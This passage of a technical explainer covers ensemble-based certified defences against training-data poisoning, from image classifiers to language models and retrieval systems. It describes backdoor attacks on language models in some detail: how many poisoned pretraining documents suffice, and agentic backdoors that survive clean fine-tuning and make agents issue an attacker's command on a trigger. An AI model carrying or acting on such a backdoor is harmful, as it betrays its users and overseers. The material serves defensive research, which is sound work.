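| 3 | 32.88% | 35.92% | 92.70% | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds |
| 4 | 24.02% | 32.06% | 91.95% | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
| 7 | 18.56% | 25.96% | 88.72% | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds |
| 9 | 15.40% | 23.57% | 86.85% | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
| 16 | 10.93% | 18.29% | 83.17% | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

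Training the whole ensemble takes less time than training the ordinary model, because each image passes through only one narrow network. Querying all 16 networks takes about six times as long as querying the ordinary model, because the computation in the first layer and the 1,000-output last layer shrinks only in proportion to the width.

The loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. With 16 parts, accuracy falls by 34 points, and no prediction can be certified against more than eight changes among 1.28 million images. The narrower networks explain little of the lost accuracy, since an ordinary model with half the width still reached 50.72% when trained on all the data, whereas four networks of that width reached 32.06% by voting. Each network made the same 20 passes over its smaller part and therefore received fewer updates, so longer training might recover some of the loss.

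Wang and Feizi use the top-100 figures as a proxy for easier tasks, where splitting the data reduces accuracy less. (DPA's certificate covers only the winning class, so a top-100 list would need a separate proof.) They suggest that the number of parts a defender can use is roughly the size of the data set divided by the number of examples a model needs for acceptable accuracy, which is the ratio N/n from the lethal dose conjecture. A defender can estimate this ratio by training one model on a small share of the data, which took about 0.2 hours here. The estimate assumes that a vote is not much more accurate than its members, which was wrong for MNIST but is closer to true for ImageNet.

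### One budget for three defences

The next table compares the computing time of DPA, Finite Aggregation and bagging on ImageNet, with about 80,000 images per model. The times per model come from Wang and Feizi's 16-part ensemble, and the comparison assumes one graphics processor.

| | DPA | Finite Aggregation, d = 16 | Bagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models to train, and to run for each query | k = 16 | kd = 256 | T = 1,000 |
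| Images per model | N/k = 80,000 | N/k = 80,000 | s = 80,000 |
| Total training data, relative to one model | 1 | d = 16 | Ts/N = 62 |
| Training time | 2.9 hours | 46 hours | 7.5 days |
| Time to classify 50,000 images | 78 seconds | 21 minutes | 81 minutes |
| Radius of a unanimous vote, insertions | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| Radius of a unanimous vote, replacements | 3 | 3 | 10 |

(The bagging radii share an error probability of 0.001 among 50,000 images and 1,000 classes. The other two drop from 8 to 7 because nearly every class can lose a tie.)

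None of these training times is prohibitive for a company. The computation needed to answer queries is harder to accept because it recurs for as long as the system runs, and here bagging needs 62 times as many model runs as DPA. The radii are tiny in all three columns because each model is still trained on a sixteenth of the data. Smaller subsamples would enlarge the radii but reduce accuracy, which is already only 11% for a network trained on 80,000 images.

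### Why voting also helps against real attacks

Wang and Feizi also attacked their ensembles. They put a black square in the centre of some training images, relabelled those images as a target class, and measured how often the same square in a test image made the ensemble predict that class.

| Square | Poisoned images | Attack success, ordinary model | Attack success, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
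| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.27% | 22.51% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.04% | 83.50% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.27% | 97.25% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.36% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.89% | 2.13% |

The vote stops some attacks hundreds of times larger than its certificates cover, partly because a single poisoned image rarely changes a model's prediction, although the proof assumes that it can. This does not explain why the vote does better than an ordinary model. Splitting the data leaves the share of poison in each part the same, so if only the share mattered, every model in the ensemble would be as easy to poison as an ordinary one.

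Wang and Feizi's explanation is that the number of poisoned examples also matters. With 1,281 poisoned images and 16 parts, each model is trained on about 80 of them. A model can memorise 80 images without learning that a black pixel in any image means the target class. They call this effect "poisoning overfitting", but it depends on the attack. With the large square, 24 poisoned images per part are enough for the attack to succeed almost every time. An attacker could therefore remove the benefit, except within the certified radius, by designing poison that works in small numbers.

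### Pretrained features

A defender can avoid much of the loss of accuracy by starting from a pretrained network. For bagging on CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues used Inception-v3, pretrained on ImageNet, to extract features from each image, then trained 1,000 classifiers on those features with only 100 images each. Certified accuracy rose considerably, because the features make such small subsamples usable. They also reduce the computation per query, because the large network processes each input only once before the 1,000 small classifiers vote.

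When the classifiers use a network pretrained on ImageNet, the certificate covers only changes to the CIFAR-10 training images. Jia and colleagues explicitly assume that the pretrained network is clean. If an attacker had poisoned ImageNet, all 1,000 classifiers would share the damage, and voting could not correct it. Partition-based defences have the same weakness when their models share a pretrained network.

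### Poisoned text in pretraining

The assumption of a clean pretrained model is hardest to justify for language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers pretrain them on vast amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and then train them further on smaller, more carefully chosen datasets.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a backdoor attack, which made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. These documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, too,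 the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor survives the later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), from Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and other institutions, found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that one can. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. Given 32 attempts at each test prompt with the trigger, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the attacker's command at least once for 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest (0.6 billion) for 13.1%. Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued it.

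Here 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents. In single training runs with a less effective trigger, reducing the number of poisoned documents to 2,500 lowered the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. The figure of 250 therefore does not apply to every attack. A backdoor that must survive further training and produce a specific action seems to need more poisoned documents than one that produces gibberish.

### What a certificate against these attacks would take

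DPA needs at least about 2r models to certify a prediction against r inserted documents, and with that minimum number, all the models must agree. The following table shows how much text that would leave for each model.

| Poisoned documents | Pretraining text | Models needed | Text per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 260 billion tokens | about 500 | 520 million tokens |
| 2,500 | 100 billion tokens | about 5,000 | 20 million tokens |
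| 500,000 | 100 billion tokens | about 1 million | 100,000 tokens |

Souly and colleagues trained their models on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using compute efficiently. At that ratio, 520 million tokens suit a model with 26 million parameters, one five-hundredth the size of the original. Each model in the last row would train on about as much text as a novel contains.

The main obstacle is that each model would have too little text to become capable, rather than the total amount of training. Giving every model enough text would require hundreds of times as much data. Storing 500 models with 13 billion parameters each would also take about 13 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and all 500 would have to run for every token. Bagging also leaves each model with too little text. For 1,000 unanimous models to certify 250 insertions, each could train on at most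 about 1/370 of the text, or 700 million tokens.

Much smaller ensembles might still stop such attacks in practice. If the count of 250 documents applied to each model separately, an attacker would need about 750 to control three of five models. Nobody has proved this, and DPA's certificate for five models covers at most two documents. Certificates for a single trained network, such as those of Sosnin and colleagues, would not need an ensemble, but their bounds loosen as networks get deeper.

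### Why free text has no simple majority

Classifiers' votes fall into a few fixed classes, but a hundred language models may answer the same question with a hundred different correct sentences, so each answer gets only one vote. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* solves this by having the models vote on each token. The winning token is added to the answer, and all models continue from that text. Each token has its own radius, and the smallest is the radius of the answer. An attack within the answer's radius cannot change the first token, so the models vote on the second from the same text as they would without the attack. The same reasoning applies to every later token. Generation is slow because every model must finish each token before any can start the next.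 Voting on whole phrases is an alternative, but it scatters the votes again. If the models choose tokens at random, as in the paper's experiments, the defender must also fix the random seeds for generation.

Keeping every token the same is often more than a user needs, since "You should" and "One should" are equally harmless. The paper therefore also certifies that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful token. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request: 11 choose "Sorry", eight choose "I" and one chooses "Sure". Two changes can make "I" win. To make "Sure" win, the attacker has to take votes from both leaders, and five changes are not enough, because they leave the vote at 7, 7 and 6. (The formula in the paper gives the target's final number of votes, so the defender must subtract the votes it had at the start.)

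### Fine-tuning and preference data

The paper's largest experiment certifies an agent's choice among 150 software tools. It splits 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tunes a copy of a pretrained model with 1 billion parameters on each. The copies then vote on which tool to use. The vote is right 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The certificate is deterministic, and half of the choices are safe against adding or removing about 249 training examples, nearly the maximum for 500 models.

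Each part has only 100 examples, fewer than one per tool, so much of the agreement among the 500 models probably comes from the pretrained model they share. The certificate assumes that this pretrained model is clean, but the attack by Hu and colleagues targets it.

On one graphics processor, an answer takes 150 seconds instead of 0.3. If the defender adapts only the last three layers, the models can share the other layers, and answering is about six times faster, but the median radius falls to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

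Developers also train models on preference data, which are pairs of answers with the better one labelled. With 20 parts, DPA guaranteed the first token of the answer against nine changes for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off raised this to 42% to 62%, a much larger gain than the four or five points it added on images. Both methods guaranteed only short stretches of text. Against one change, DPA guaranteed about six tokens on average and the run-off about eight, but against nine changes neither averaged more than 1.3.

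For harmful first tokens, separate certificates covered 26% to 55% of prompts at nine changes, and a collective certificate reportedly covered 93% to 99%. The collective figures look too high. For Gemma2-2B, the separate certificates leave 34% of prompts open to an attack on seven of the 20 models. An attacker who controls any nine models can change the outcome for most of those prompts, so one attack should affect about a fifth of the batch or more, but the collective certificate's limit is only 4.5%. The optimisation problem as printed may explain the gap, because it lets the attacker use only models that already vote for the harmful token, which is the reverse of what the proof describes.

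The paper also tested a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of cases against a single model and in at most 5.73% against the vote of 20 models. This resembles the result on ImageNet, but each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so they may have learned less of everything, including the poison.

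*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes or down-weights the preference pairs with the greatest influence on training, instead of using an ensemble. This makes a single model more resistant to attack, which is a different aim from certifying individual answers.

Randomised smoothing has also been applied to language models. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* describes a 2025 defence by He and colleagues that randomly alters text to certify models against backdoors. TextGuard, which divides text by words, is a deterministic alternative for text classification.

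### Retrieved documents and examples in the prompt

Many systems search a collection of documents for each question and give the best matches to a language model. An attacker who can add documents to the collection can influence answers without changing the training data. Voting takes much less computation here because one trained model can produce all the votes.

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) divide the retrieved passages into separate groups and have the model answer from each group on its own. One malicious passage can affect only one of these answers, as in DPA. The first version of the method combines free-text answers by collecting keywords that appear in many of them and asking the model to write a final answer from those keywords. The second combines the next-token probabilities from all the groups and uses the most likely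 token only when its lead is large enough. For some questions, the method certifies a minimum answer quality against any attack with a limited number of malicious passages. The grouping involves no random sampling, so the certificate is deterministic if the model always gives the same output for the same input.

*PRA-RAG* (2026) instead samples overlapping subsets, by default three texts out of eight, much as bagging does. There are only 56 such subsets, so a defender could skip the sampling, have the model answer from every subset, and count the votes exactly. Because the subsets overlap, however, one malicious text appears in 21 of them, and at least one of two malicious texts appears in 36, which is a majority. If the model answered from each of the eight texts separately, three malicious texts would still leave five clean answers, but no answer could combine facts from two texts.

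The same approach could protect the worked examples that users put into a prompt, since the proof does not depend on where the texts come from. Related work covers classifiers that learn from a handful of examples. FCert (2024) compares a new input with the examples of each class and limits the effect of a few poisoned ones, and *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) addresses the adaptation of pretrained models that use language. In all these cases the certificate covers a few items in a small set, which is a far larger share than any certificate for pretraining data could reach.
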